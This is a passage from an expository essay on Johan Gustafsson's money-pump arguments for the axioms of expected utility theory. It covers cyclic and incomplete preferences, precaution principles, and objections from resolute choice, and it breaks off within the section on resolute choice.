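# Johan Gustafsson's Money-Pump Arguments: defending the axioms of expected utility by exploitability

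## What a money-pump argument is, and why looking ahead does not save cyclic preferences

A money-pump argument tries to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational because someone with those preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance exactly what choices they would face. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend Expected Utility Theory, the standard formal account of rational preference under risk. He rebuilds them to work even against people who look ahead and stick to a plan, whom many philosophers had come to think money pumps could not exploit. He also lists the premises each argument needs.

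The theory concerns prospects. A final outcome describes everything the agent cares about, and a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes (a sure thing is the limiting case). Expected Utility Theory holds that there is some function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when

Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. Any function u will do, so the theory constrains the structure of preferences and leaves their content open. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, it follows from four axioms. Write X ≻ Y for "X is strictly preferred to Y".

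- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then a chance p of X (with Z otherwise) is strictly preferred to the same chance of Y (with Z otherwise).
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is preferred to Y, and Y is preferred to some other gamble between them.

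Gustafsson offers money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and for Continuity something he acknowledges is only almost a money pump. He starts with Acyclicity, a weaker requirement than Transitivity, which says that strict preferences must never run in a circle.

The book's opening example goes back to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published the first version in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The other available contracts are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the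 original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to make the same trades again.

Preferences like A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can have ordinary causes. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the difference can't be tasted. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three, but can taste the difference between one and three, has a sweet tooth, and so prefers three to one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), gives a starker case with a hundred options compared in a hundred respects. Each option is better than its predecessor in ninety-nine respects, and the first is better than the last in ninety-nine. Anyone who prefers whichever option is better in the overwhelming majority of respects will have cyclic preferences.

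### How foresight stops the standard pump

The dean's scheme is easier to analyse with a single payment at the end. Gustafsson calls a prospect a souring of another if it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Let A− be a souring of A, say A minus a small sum, with A ≻ A− ≻ B. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and stops if she refuses any offer. If she treats each offer as the only one she will ever get, she accepts all three and ends with A−.

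That proves little if the exploiter knows what is coming and she does not, since losing to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that she is irrational. So the argument has to assume that she knows the whole sequence of offers. But then she can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice, treating it as fixed, and working back to the present. At the third offer, she would take A−, which she prefers to B. At the second, accepting would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, so presumably she also prefers it to A−, and she would refuse. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves her with A. She accepts and keeps C, which she prefers to A, without paying anything.

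The pump also fails if she happens to prefer A− to C. She would then accept the second and third offers, foresee that the first trade leads to A−, and refuse it. For a time foresight therefore seemed to stop the pump, as Rabinowicz himself had argued in 1995, but in 1997 he found a pump that it does not stop. There are three rounds, and whenever the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round, so refusing no longer ensures that she keeps what she holds. In the last round she would accept whatever is on offer. Working back, accepting in the first round leads to A−, while refusing puts her one trade behind and leads to B. She prefers A− to B, so she trades all three times and pays to get A back.

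The weak spot in this pump is backward induction itself. To work out what refusing the first offer would lead to, the agent has to predict her behaviour at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, and it is unclear why she should expect to be rational there. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), considers the branch on which she has refused twice against her own preferences. Two isolated slips would be quite a coincidence, so she might reasonably conclude that on that branch she is disposed to act irrationally. Once she may doubt her later choices, backward induction no longer requires her to accept the first offer.

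Dougherty proposed a money pump that avoids backward induction. The agent holds one unit each of A, B and C, and each trade is worth accepting whatever she does about the other trades. The pump works only if the goods come in units, her taste for another unit does not depend on how many she has, and one choice does not causally influence the next. Dougherty concedes that it does not work against someone whose preferences cycle over single pints of ice cream but stop cycling once she owns two.

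### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a better repair, which Gustafsson's book adopts. The agent again starts with A, but this time accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing brings the next one. At node 1 the exploiter offers A− for A, in effect asking her to give him money for nothing. At node 2 he offers B for A. At node 3 he offers C for A, and if she refuses again, she keeps A. The table lists the choices from last to first.

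| Node | Accepting gives her | Refusing leads to | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | C |
| 2 | B | C | B |
| 1 | A− | B | A− |

So she pays at once. Three refusals would have kept A for free, but she can see that she would not refuse three times.

Every choice that backward induction recommends in this tree ends the problem immediately. Rabinowicz calls such problems BI-terminating. This property answers the worry about trust, because the argument no longer requires the agent to stay rational, or to trust herself, after an irrational choice. It requires only that she is rational at nodes she can reach without choosing irrationally, and that she trusts herself to be rational at other such nodes. The proof is by contradiction.

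Suppose she could reach all three nodes without choosing irrationally. Then she would take C at node 3, and at node 2 she would trust herself to do so. Refusing at node 2 would get her C, and accepting would get her B, which she prefers. So refusing at node 2 is irrational. But she can reach node 3 only by refusing at node 2, which contradicts the supposition.

Now suppose she could reach node 2 without choosing irrationally, which means that refusing at node 1 is not irrational. The previous step showed that one of the two refusals has to be irrational, so it is the one at node 2, and she would take B there. At node 1 she trusts herself to do that, so she is choosing between A− and B. She prefers A−, so refusing at node 1 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Refusing at node 1 is therefore irrational, and rationality requires her to pay. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that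 paying need not be irrational as well, because if she expects to take B later, she prefers A−.

No such proof works for the persistent exploiter. If she accepts his first offer, she faces further choices, so to show that refusing is irrational, one must know that accepting would end in A−. But if accepting were itself irrational, anything might follow. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) described a related problem in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats herself by passing up a sure bonus. He held at the time that outright exploitation would need a tree that is not BI-terminating. The 2020 pump refutes this by turning the bonus missed at the end into a payment made at the start.

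Longer cycles only require more offers. Given A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁, the exploiter first offers a souring of A₁, then A₂, A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. The agent would accept Aₙ at the end, so she would accept the offer before it, and so on back to the first.

The loss can also be as large as the exploiter likes, provided each preference in the cycle survives a one-cent price difference however much the options already cost. Suppose the last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three cents, continuing back round the cycle to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the first offer because she prefers it to B for a cent less. The scheme requires about a hundred million offers, but she sees only the first. The argument would work just as well if she paid a cent for what was free, but the larger loss answers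 the complaint that money pumps only cost people small change.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four principles in addition to the restricted form of backward induction and the assumption that such a sequence of offers is possible.

Unidimensional Continuity of Preference is the principle that if X ≻ Y, then some souring of X is still preferred to Y. Without it, an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid exploitation by never being willing to pay anything for what she prefers. A person might care only about things that come in discrete steps, so that even the smallest souring of X is no better than Y. For such cases, Gustafsson replaces the certain souring with a small chance of it. The exploiter then gets paid only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

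Under Decision-Tree Separability, the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. This excludes nothing at node 1, where the whole tree lies ahead. At nodes 2 and 3, it makes irrelevant both the fact that she has passed up A− and any plan she made earlier. People who believe in sticking to plans reject the principle because it disregards those plans.

The Principle of Unexploitability is central to the argument. Suppose an agent prefers X to its souring X− and knows what decision problem she faces. Suppose also that exactly one available plan amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, that this plan gets her X, and that another available plan gets her X−. Under the principle, if she is rational, she does not follow the plan that gets her X−. The principle involves an exploiter because a simpler rule, condemning anyone who ends with X− when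 she could have had X, would condemn people with faultless preferences. For example, anyone who faces an endless series of ever better offers must pass up something better when she stops. John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump also illustrates the difference between breaking this simpler rule and being exploited. In it, an agent with cyclic preferences always ends up with a soured option whose unsoured version she could have had, but she may start with A and finish with C−, which she prefers to A, so it is hard to say who has exploited whom.

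Together, these principles mean that the agent at node 1 violates a requirement of rationality whatever she does, because backward induction requires her to take A− and the Principle of Unexploitability forbids it. Gustafsson concludes that she should not have had those preferences, rather than that she should refuse A−. For this he needs the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if some combination of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. The rationale is that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, such as whether she happens to meet an exploiter like the dean. The argument therefore holds even if nobody is likely to run the Upfront Money Pump on anyone. It also holds if she would revise her preferences when the exploiter appears, since having to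 give up the cycle to be safe is what the argument set out to show.

Johanna Thoma has questioned combining the two requirements that conflict at node 1. On her view, backward induction makes sense if rationality means doing well by one's preferences over the options still available, while judging whole plans makes sense if it means doing well by one's preferences over the options available at the start. Neither standard supports both requirements. Gustafsson replies that one can hold people to both standards, because they never conflict for anyone who conforms to Expected Utility Theory. This shows that the standards are consistent, but it gives someone who accepts only one of them little reason to adopt the other.

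Rabinowicz goes further and doubts that exploitability proves irrationality at all, because an attitude with bad consequences can still be well grounded. His example is a person who expects to be brainwashed into doubting something for which she has good evidence. She is right not to defer to her future opinion, yet a bookmaker who knows her probabilities can sell her a series of bets on which she is certain to lose. The parallel is imperfect, since she is exploitable because her beliefs will later go wrong, whereas the agent in the Upfront Money Pump has the same preferences throughout. Still, if comparing options in many respects can justify cyclic preferences, no money pump addresses that justification. The 2020 paper, which Rabinowicz co-wrote, expressly leaves open whether being pumpable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson answers that it does by adopting the Principle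 of Preferential Invulnerability, but a reader who rejects the principle can accept every step about nodes 1 to 3 and keep the cyclic preferences.

### Three attempted escapes

One objection is that the agent never had the option of keeping A. At node 1 she cannot make her later self refuse twice more, so taking A− gives up nothing she could have secured. Gustafsson agrees that her choice at node 1 looks rational given her preferences, but he is arguing against the preferences themselves. Their cyclicity is all that prevents her from securing A.

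Another is that the options need a finer description. Perhaps she prefers A− to B, but prefers B to "A− when she could have kept A". She can then refuse at node 1 without going against any preference. But if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, nobody has cyclic preferences, because a suitable description removes any apparent cycle. Still, some fine descriptions are clearly legitimate. John Broome's example is a man who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, since staying at home would then look cowardly. Staying at home when it looks cowardly and staying at home when it doesn't are different outcomes, so his preferences contain no cycle.

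To separate the good cases from the bad, Gustafsson proposes the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Rationality allows a person to care about cowardice, but he argues that it does not allow her to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped. In the standard pump, by the time she chooses between B and A−, her chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. In the Upfront Money Pump, nothing is sunk yet at node 1, so he argues instead from what she can predict. She knows that she would take B at node 2 and so will not end up with A whatever she does now, which means she should count A as already lost.

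This is the most delicate step in the defence, because the charge against her is that she paid for what she could have kept for free, yet the defence requires her to regard it as something she cannot keep. Gustafsson can hold both because "could have kept" means only that she could intentionally follow the plan of refusing every offer, while "cannot keep" means that she could not do so rationally. Someone who thinks blame depends only on what she could rationally do will not be persuaded by the charge. Gustafsson also grants that ruling out some preferences because of their content departs from a purely formal decision theory.

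Arif Ahmed proposes self-regulation as a way to avoid the pump. A self-regulating agent asks which prospects she would choose if she could pick directly among all the available plans. Where she can, she then avoids any option that might lead to a prospect outside that set. Her cyclic preferences leave her with no best prospect, so she needs another rule for choosing. Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes a prospect if some rival is preferred to it and to everything it is preferred to. It keeps A, B and C but excludes A−, with A as the rival. She therefore refuses at node 1, and the exploiter gets nothing.

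Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies to an agent with a policy of refusing, because if refusing is irrational, having the policy does not make it rational. Ahmed answers that she still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this beside the point, since the dispute is over whether rationality permits cyclic preferences.

He also builds a pump that exploits her. She starts with a lottery that gives A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter first offers to replace it with the same lottery over A−, B− and C−. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers a swap: C−− in exchange for A, A−− for B, or B−− for C, where two minus signs mark a prospect soured twice. If the sourings are small enough, she will accept any of these swaps. Refusing at the start therefore amounts to choosing an even lottery over the twice-soured prospects, which is worse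 than an even lottery over the once-soured ones. Both are worse than the lottery she began with, so self-regulation cannot rule out either, and she accepts the first offer. This version needs an extra premise, that she prefers a lottery to one with equally likely but soured prizes. Gustafsson observes in a footnote that her preferences already conflict, because the original lottery is better when judged by its equally likely prizes, yet the twice-soured one gives her something she prefers on every draw.

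### Whether the pump needs time

In 2013 Gustafsson had argued that none of this was necessary. If the candidate has a single choice among A, B and C, she will prefer another contract to whichever one she takes, and he argued that choosing against one's preference is what makes being pumped irrational. Because there is no sequence of trades, foresight and planning cannot help her.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, found a gap in this argument, which assumes that preferences between pairs still hold when all three options are available. Broome's traveller, asked to choose among home, Rome and the mountains, may happily pick Rome, which looks cultured and not cowardly. Levy adds that the gap remains even where rationality forbids distinguishing C-rather-than-A from C-rather-than-B, because C-rather-than-either may still be different. Forcing the candidate to choose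 therefore does not guarantee that she picks something she likes less than an alternative. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice cannot reveal a cycle, since whatever a person picks is thereby what she most prefers. That objection depends on inferring preferences from choices, so it has little force against Gustafsson's 2022 book, where a preference is a disposition to rank prospects in a certain way when comparing them.

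Levy's objection is harder to meet, and it gives a reason to keep the sequence of choices. In both the persistent exploiter's pump and the Upfront Money Pump, once the agent has predicted her later choices, she compares just two prospects at each node. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a reasonable choice from the whole set, and vicious if she cannot. An agent with a benign cycle can choose reasonably among all three prospects at once, but if she reasons by backward induction, she never faces that choice in either pump.

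## Why incomplete preferences are said to be exploitable, and which axioms depend on that

Someone with cyclic preferences has a preference between any two of her options, but people can also depart from Expected Utility Theory by having too few preferences. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a person has to choose between caring for their mother and fighting for their country. They may neither prefer one option to the other nor be indifferent between them, which violates Completeness. Whether this is irrational also matters for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson uses Completeness in his arguments for all of them.

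### Telling a gap from indifference

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and she has no precise way of trading money against fulfilment. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar on the poet's salary would settle the matter. If the extra dollar leaves her as undecided as before, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, written X ∥ Y, which means that neither prospect is at least as preferred as the other. (With indifference, each is at least as preferred as the other.)

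These definitions alone make no practical difference. Relabelling every indifference as a gap in preferences that satisfy Expected Utility Theory would not make them easier to exploit. So Gustafsson adds Weak Insensitivity to Souring: if X ∥ Y, then the gap survives some souring of X or some souring of Y. This holds by stipulation, because he counts a person as indifferent whenever any loss on either side, however small, would break the tie.

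Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, by contrast, is a substantive premise. It says that if a gap between X and Y survives some souring of X, it also survives some souring of Y. Gustafsson argues that a gap reflects perplexity about how two things compare, and that if this perplexity persists when one of them is made somewhat worse, it should also persist when the other is. The premise holds on a common model of gaps, in which the person is undecided between several complete rankings. If one ranking puts law ahead by some margin and another puts poetry ahead by some margin, a small enough pay cut in either career leaves the rankings in disagreement. The premise is harder to apply to a gap between existing and never having existed, since it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the premise to outcomes that someone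 could face in a decision.

Gustafsson treats preferences as dispositions, so Completeness doesn't require anyone to have considered every pair of options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing a list of all the sums. A person's preferences are incomplete only if, after comparing two options, she would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

### A pump that may not pay

Suppose that the would-be lawyer or poet holds a contract to work as a lawyer (A). Let B be a contract to work as a poet, and let A− be the same as A but with $1 less pay. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, she can keep A at node 1 or move to node 2, where she chooses between A− and B. She has a preferential gap between A− and B, so neither choice would be irrational, and she can't use backward induction at node 1 to predict which she would make. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may move to node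 2. If she then chooses A−, she ends up with the same job at $1 less pay than if she had kept A.

But she might take B, and then the exploiter has only swapped one contract for another, perhaps to no advantage. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, and this one is not forcing. He also considers a variant in which either first move leads her to a choice where she could, without being irrational, pay for something she could have had for free, but the exploiter may again end up with an ordinary swap.

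### From a bad sequence to a rule of precaution

Gustafsson builds a forcing money pump by asking which of the agent's choices is the mistake if she moves on and then takes A−. His answer has four premises.

1. The Irrationality of Single Sourings: if she prefers A to A− and knows the whole decision problem, then moving on and taking A− is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. The Principle of Rational Decomposition: if her beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. Otherwise there would be no moment at which she did anything wrong, and so no moment at which the requirement could have guided her.
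3. Decision-Tree Separability: the mistake cannot be at node 2. By then A is gone, and she has no preference between the options that remain. So the mistake is the choice to move on.
4. The Principle of Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So moving on is irrational even if she would go on to take B.

The result is Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent prefers X to its souring X− and does not prefer Y to X−. If she knows she can either take X now or move to a choice between X− and Y, rationality requires her to take X.

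One could instead place the agent's mistake at node 2. There she might reason that her move from node 1 was presumably rational, that it would not have been rational if it led to A−, and that she must therefore take B. Gustafsson again appeals to sunk costs, arguing that at node 2 she has no reason to care whether her earlier choice turns out well. In 2016 he held that moving on from node 1 is irrational if she later takes A− and permissible if she later takes B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

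The rule protects her from the Single-Souring Money Pump by making her keep A at node 1, but the same caution makes her exploitable in other cases.

### The Precaution Money Pump

She again starts with A. The exploiter offers her A− at node 1, A−− (the lawyer's contract with $2 less pay) at node 2, and B at node 3. Accepting any offer ends the trading. If she refuses all three, she chooses between A and B− at node 4. The gaps in her preferences are wide enough that she has no preference between A−− and B, or between A and B−. The table works back from the last node.

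| Node | She can take | Or go on, which leads to | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A or B− | nothing further | either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | B, by precaution |
| 2 | A−− | B | either |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | A−, by precaution |

At node 3, going on could leave her with B−, which is worse than the B she can have now, and could not get her anything she prefers to B. At node 1, going on could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which she does not prefer to A−. So rationality requires her to take A− at once. She loses a dollar, although she could have kept the lawyer's contract at full pay by refusing three offers and choosing A at node 4. If small differences in money do not close the gaps, an exploiter can extend the scheme backwards until she pays a large sum to be rid of him.

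Unlike the Upfront Money Pump, this problem is not BI-terminating, because she can refuse at node 2 without irrationality and face a further choice. Gustafsson still avoids assuming that she stays rational after an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach every node without choosing irrationally. Precaution would then make refusing at node 3 irrational, so she could not reach node 4 without irrationality, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that she could get as far as node 3 but not node 4. She would take B at node 3, so her choice at node 2 would be between A−− and B. Precaution would then make refusing at node 1 irrational, which again contradicts the supposition. Finally, suppose she could get as far as node 2 but not node 3. Refusing at node 2 would then be irrational, so she would take A−− there. But she prefers A− to A−−, so refusing at node 1 would be irrational in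 this case too.

### Does a confident agent need precaution?

Suppose her rule is to take the lawyer's contract whenever she is undecided between law and poetry, and she is certain that she will follow it. She predicts that she would choose A at node 4. At node 3 she would therefore be choosing between B and A, and by her rule she would go on. At nodes 1 and 2, going on leads to A, which she prefers to A− and to A−−. She refuses every offer, keeps A at full pay, and never chooses against a preference, so she seems to have nothing to guard against.

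Gustafsson replies that the derivation of the precaution principle makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so its premises should be no less plausible when she is certain of her later choice. He suspects that the objection seems plausible because of a related idea, that it would be irrational for her to break her own rule at the later node. That idea conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. It belongs to what he calls the Conservative Approach, on which a person follows a plan she has adopted unless she prefers not to. If rationality required this approach, the Precaution Money Pump would be blocked.

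The confident agent has a stronger defence against this reply than Gustafsson suggests. He grants that the rationality of a choice can depend on what she expects to choose later, and denies only that it can depend on what she will actually choose. Suppose that in the Single-Souring Money Pump she is certain, with good reason, that she would take B, moves on, but then takes A−. His premises imply that one of her two choices was irrational. A natural alternative is that both choices were reasonable and her well-founded prediction was false.

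Rabinowicz's proposed counterexample to Rational Decomposition comes close to this. His agent is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Trading A for B is fine on the first ranking and trading B for A− is fine on the second, but making both trades is bad on either, since she ends up with A− instead of A. Gustafsson objected that this agent looks only one trade ahead. Rabinowicz then suggested giving her a high but mistaken confidence that she would stop at B. Gustafsson replied that if the sequence is irrational but no single choice in it is, the irrationality never guides her away from completing the sequence. That is a fair point against someone who calls the sequence irrational and each choice acceptable. But a critic can also deny that the sequence is irrational when the agent had good reason to expect a different ending. The Irrationality of Single Sourings requires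 only that she know the decision problem, and she can know every offer without knowing what she will do.

The argument is more persuasive against someone who has no idea how she would break the tie. If she moves on from A in the Single-Souring Money Pump, she could end up with something she likes less than A, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson generalises this reasoning into a rule he calls precautionary backward induction. It rules out an option if later choices that are not irrational could make it turn out worse than an alternative, and no such choices could make it turn out better. He says the case for this general rule is slightly less conclusive than his derivation of the minimal one.

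### Why this pump is weaker than the one for cycles

Even defenders of money pumps consider the argument for Completeness weaker than the one for Transitivity. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, accepts that people with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps but argues that the pump for Transitivity is more serious. In their joint paper, Francis and Gustafsson concede that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones. In the book, the extra assumptions are the two about souring and, for the precaution principle, Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence and the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Gustafsson has since returned to Completeness in *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness* (2025).

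Gaps can also cause trouble when people who have them compare gambles. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for such people will violate Transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle, under which people should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. Francis and Gustafsson show how a cycle results from a stronger rule, under which people should prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is preferred in some state of the world and dispreferred in none. Let A+ be the lawyer's job with an extra dollar, and take three equally likely states.

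| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

In state 1, G₁ pays a dollar more than G₂ for the same job. In the other two states, they give different jobs, and she has a preferential gap between those jobs. So under the rule she prefers G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, she prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. An exploiter could then use the Upfront Money Pump against her, which needs no precaution principle.

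An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this cycle by giving up the rule. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should instead prefer whichever gamble gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers, regardless of which outcomes occur in which states. All three gambles offer equal chances of A+, A and B, so this approach gives her no reason to prefer any of them. The cycle is therefore an objection to one way of acting on incomplete preferences, and the case against having them still depends on the Precaution Money Pump.

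### What the other axioms borrow

A reader who rejects that pump also loses Gustafsson's arguments for other requirements that rely on Completeness. The table shows which axioms he treats as already established when he argues for each requirement.

| Requirement | Axioms the argument relies on |
|---|---|
| Acyclicity | none |
| Strong Acyclicity | none |
| Weak Independence | none |
| No Allais preferences | none |
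| Transitivity | Completeness |
| Strong Independence | Completeness, Transitivity |
| Continuity | Completeness, Transitivity, strong Independence |

Strong Acyclicity says that if each item in a chain is at least as preferred as the next, then the last is not strictly preferred to the first. It is the closest principle to Transitivity that Gustafsson can defend without Completeness. To defend Transitivity itself, he also has to rule out the case where someone ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but neither prefers one of A and C to the other nor is indifferent between them.

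Gustafsson handles the remaining violations by turning them into cycles. Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C but is indifferent between C and A. If A− is a slightly soured version of A, with A ≻ A− ≻ B, then she should prefer C to A−, which gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B. Gustafsson admits that inferring this preference from her indifference assumes a little of what he wants to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. He answers that such indifference is as insensitive to souring as a preferential gap, so a version of the Precaution Money Pump exploits it. For that person, the case for Transitivity also depends on the precaution principle. Gustafsson gives a second derivation that avoids the disputed step by building a cycle out of gambles.

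The weak form of Independence says that someone who prefers A to B must not reverse that preference when each is replaced by a gamble with the same chance of giving C instead. In the Independence Money Pump, someone who does reverse it starts with a gamble that gives B if some event happens and C otherwise. The exploiter offers to swap this gamble for a soured (slightly worse) version. If she refuses and the event happens, he will offer her A in exchange for B. She foresees that she would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing the gamble on A or C, which she likes less than the soured gamble on B or C. She therefore accepts the soured gamble, even though she could have kept the original by refusing both offers. The argument doesn't need a precaution principle.

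Expected Utility Theory requires the strong form of Independence, on which an agent who prefers A to B must prefer the gamble on A to the gamble on B. This also excludes indifference and a preferential gap between the two gambles. Completeness rules out the gap. To rule out indifference, Gustafsson replaces A with a slightly worse version and uses Transitivity to derive a preference reversal that the Independence Money Pump can exploit.

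The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to Independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. To exploit someone with these preferences, Gustafsson starts her with a coin toss between the two gambles she likes less. Whichever way the coin lands, she would pay to swap the result for the gamble she prefers. But a coin toss between the two preferred gambles gives the same overall chance of each prize, so the later payments don't improve her overall chances. She foresees this and pays a smaller fee at the outset to avoid them, though she could have refused every offer and paid nothing. The argument requires her to prefer a gamble to one with equally likely but worse prizes, which even people who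 defend Allais preferences can accept. It does not use Completeness, so someone who allows preferential gaps has no special reason to resist it.

For Continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money pump. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for a second bar. She holds a gamble that almost certainly gives her two bars and otherwise kills her. She will pay a fixed amount to have two bars for certain, even when the chance of death is arbitrarily close to zero. In return, the exploiter takes on only a tiny chance of having to save her life. But she does get something for her money, so the Principle of Unexploitability does not imply that she is irrational. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle against paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, and he concedes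 that it may be less plausible.

No other series of trades would close this gap in the argument. Gustafsson describes an agent who compares gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, and considers the chance of the next worst only to break ties. If her preferences over final outcomes are complete and transitive, she satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but violates Continuity, and no exploiter can lead her into a sure loss.

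## Can an agent escape by sticking to a plan?

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays because she foresees that she would not refuse three offers in a row. If she could decide at the start to refuse them all and then do so, she would keep A for free. Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent follows a plan she has adopted even when she would choose differently without it.

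The plan leads to A, which the agent prefers to both A− and B, the options she refuses at nodes 1 and 2. She has to refuse something she prefers to what she holds only at node 3, when the exploiter offers C. If her earlier resolution makes that refusal rational, Decision-Tree Separability is false, because whether a choice is rational then depends on more than the outcomes she can still reach.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice sounds plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He distinguishes six accounts of it in the literature and traces three of them to different works by McClennen.

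### Resisting, changing or removing the preference

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, she refuses C at node 3 even though she still prefers it. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, so if she prefers, all things considered, to deviate from the plan, then refusing is irrational. David Gauthier's rationale for refusing is that she prefers keeping A to A−, which she would have ended up with had she made no plan. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan at node 1, but at node 3 the alternative to keeping A is C, which she prefers.

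As Rabinowicz (2014) reads him in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, McClennen thinks later selves should follow a plan because it is a reasonable compromise between the preferences of all the selves who carry it out, and all of them benefit from it. He does not think an earlier self can bind them merely by adopting the plan. The agent at node 3 has benefited, since without the plan she would be holding A−. But she would keep that benefit even if she now took C. So the defence works only if she has reason to do her part in a bargain with herself after she has received her share.

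Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, also treats resolute choice as cooperation between successive selves. He points out that without separability, an agent can't use dynamic programming, which solves a decision tree by finding the best choice at the last nodes and working backwards. He proposes computationally tractable procedures that still prevent money pumps.

The Revision Approach removes the conflict at node 3 by having the agent change her preferences when she adopts the plan. She now prefers A to each of A−, B and C, so no later offer tempts her. Gustafsson regards this as a concession, because if she has to replace her cyclic preferences to be safe, the original preferences still look irrational. He also isn't troubled by evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely, since people who change their preferences to stop the losses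 have learned the lesson of the argument.

He also objects that this approach changes the decision problem. The original tree gives her one way to refuse the first offer, but this approach gives her two, since she can refuse and keep her preferences or refuse and revise them. Adding the second option does not protect her from exploitation, because revising her preferences might have drawbacks serious enough that she would not do it, and she would then face the original money pump. For Gustafsson, one such situation is enough to show that her preferences are irrational, because he holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force a violation of rationality in one.

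On the Constraint Approach, adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of ability, since people can usually break the plans they make. If she could remove her later options, doing so would again be an extra option at the start, just as Odysseus could choose to sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. This extra option could also have a prohibitive cost.

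Rabinowicz argued in 2000 that resolute choice need not change the problem in this way, because a resolute agent could still accept each new offer but decides not to. This answers the charge that she has altered the tree, but it does not explain why she should refuse C when she is free to take it.

### Caring about the plan

Perhaps she refuses C because she wants to be steadfast. On the Second-Order Approach, she keeps her ordinary preference for C, but a higher-order preference for honouring her commitments overrides it. Gustafsson replies that if she cares about commitments, that concern belongs in her overall preferences, which the axioms govern.

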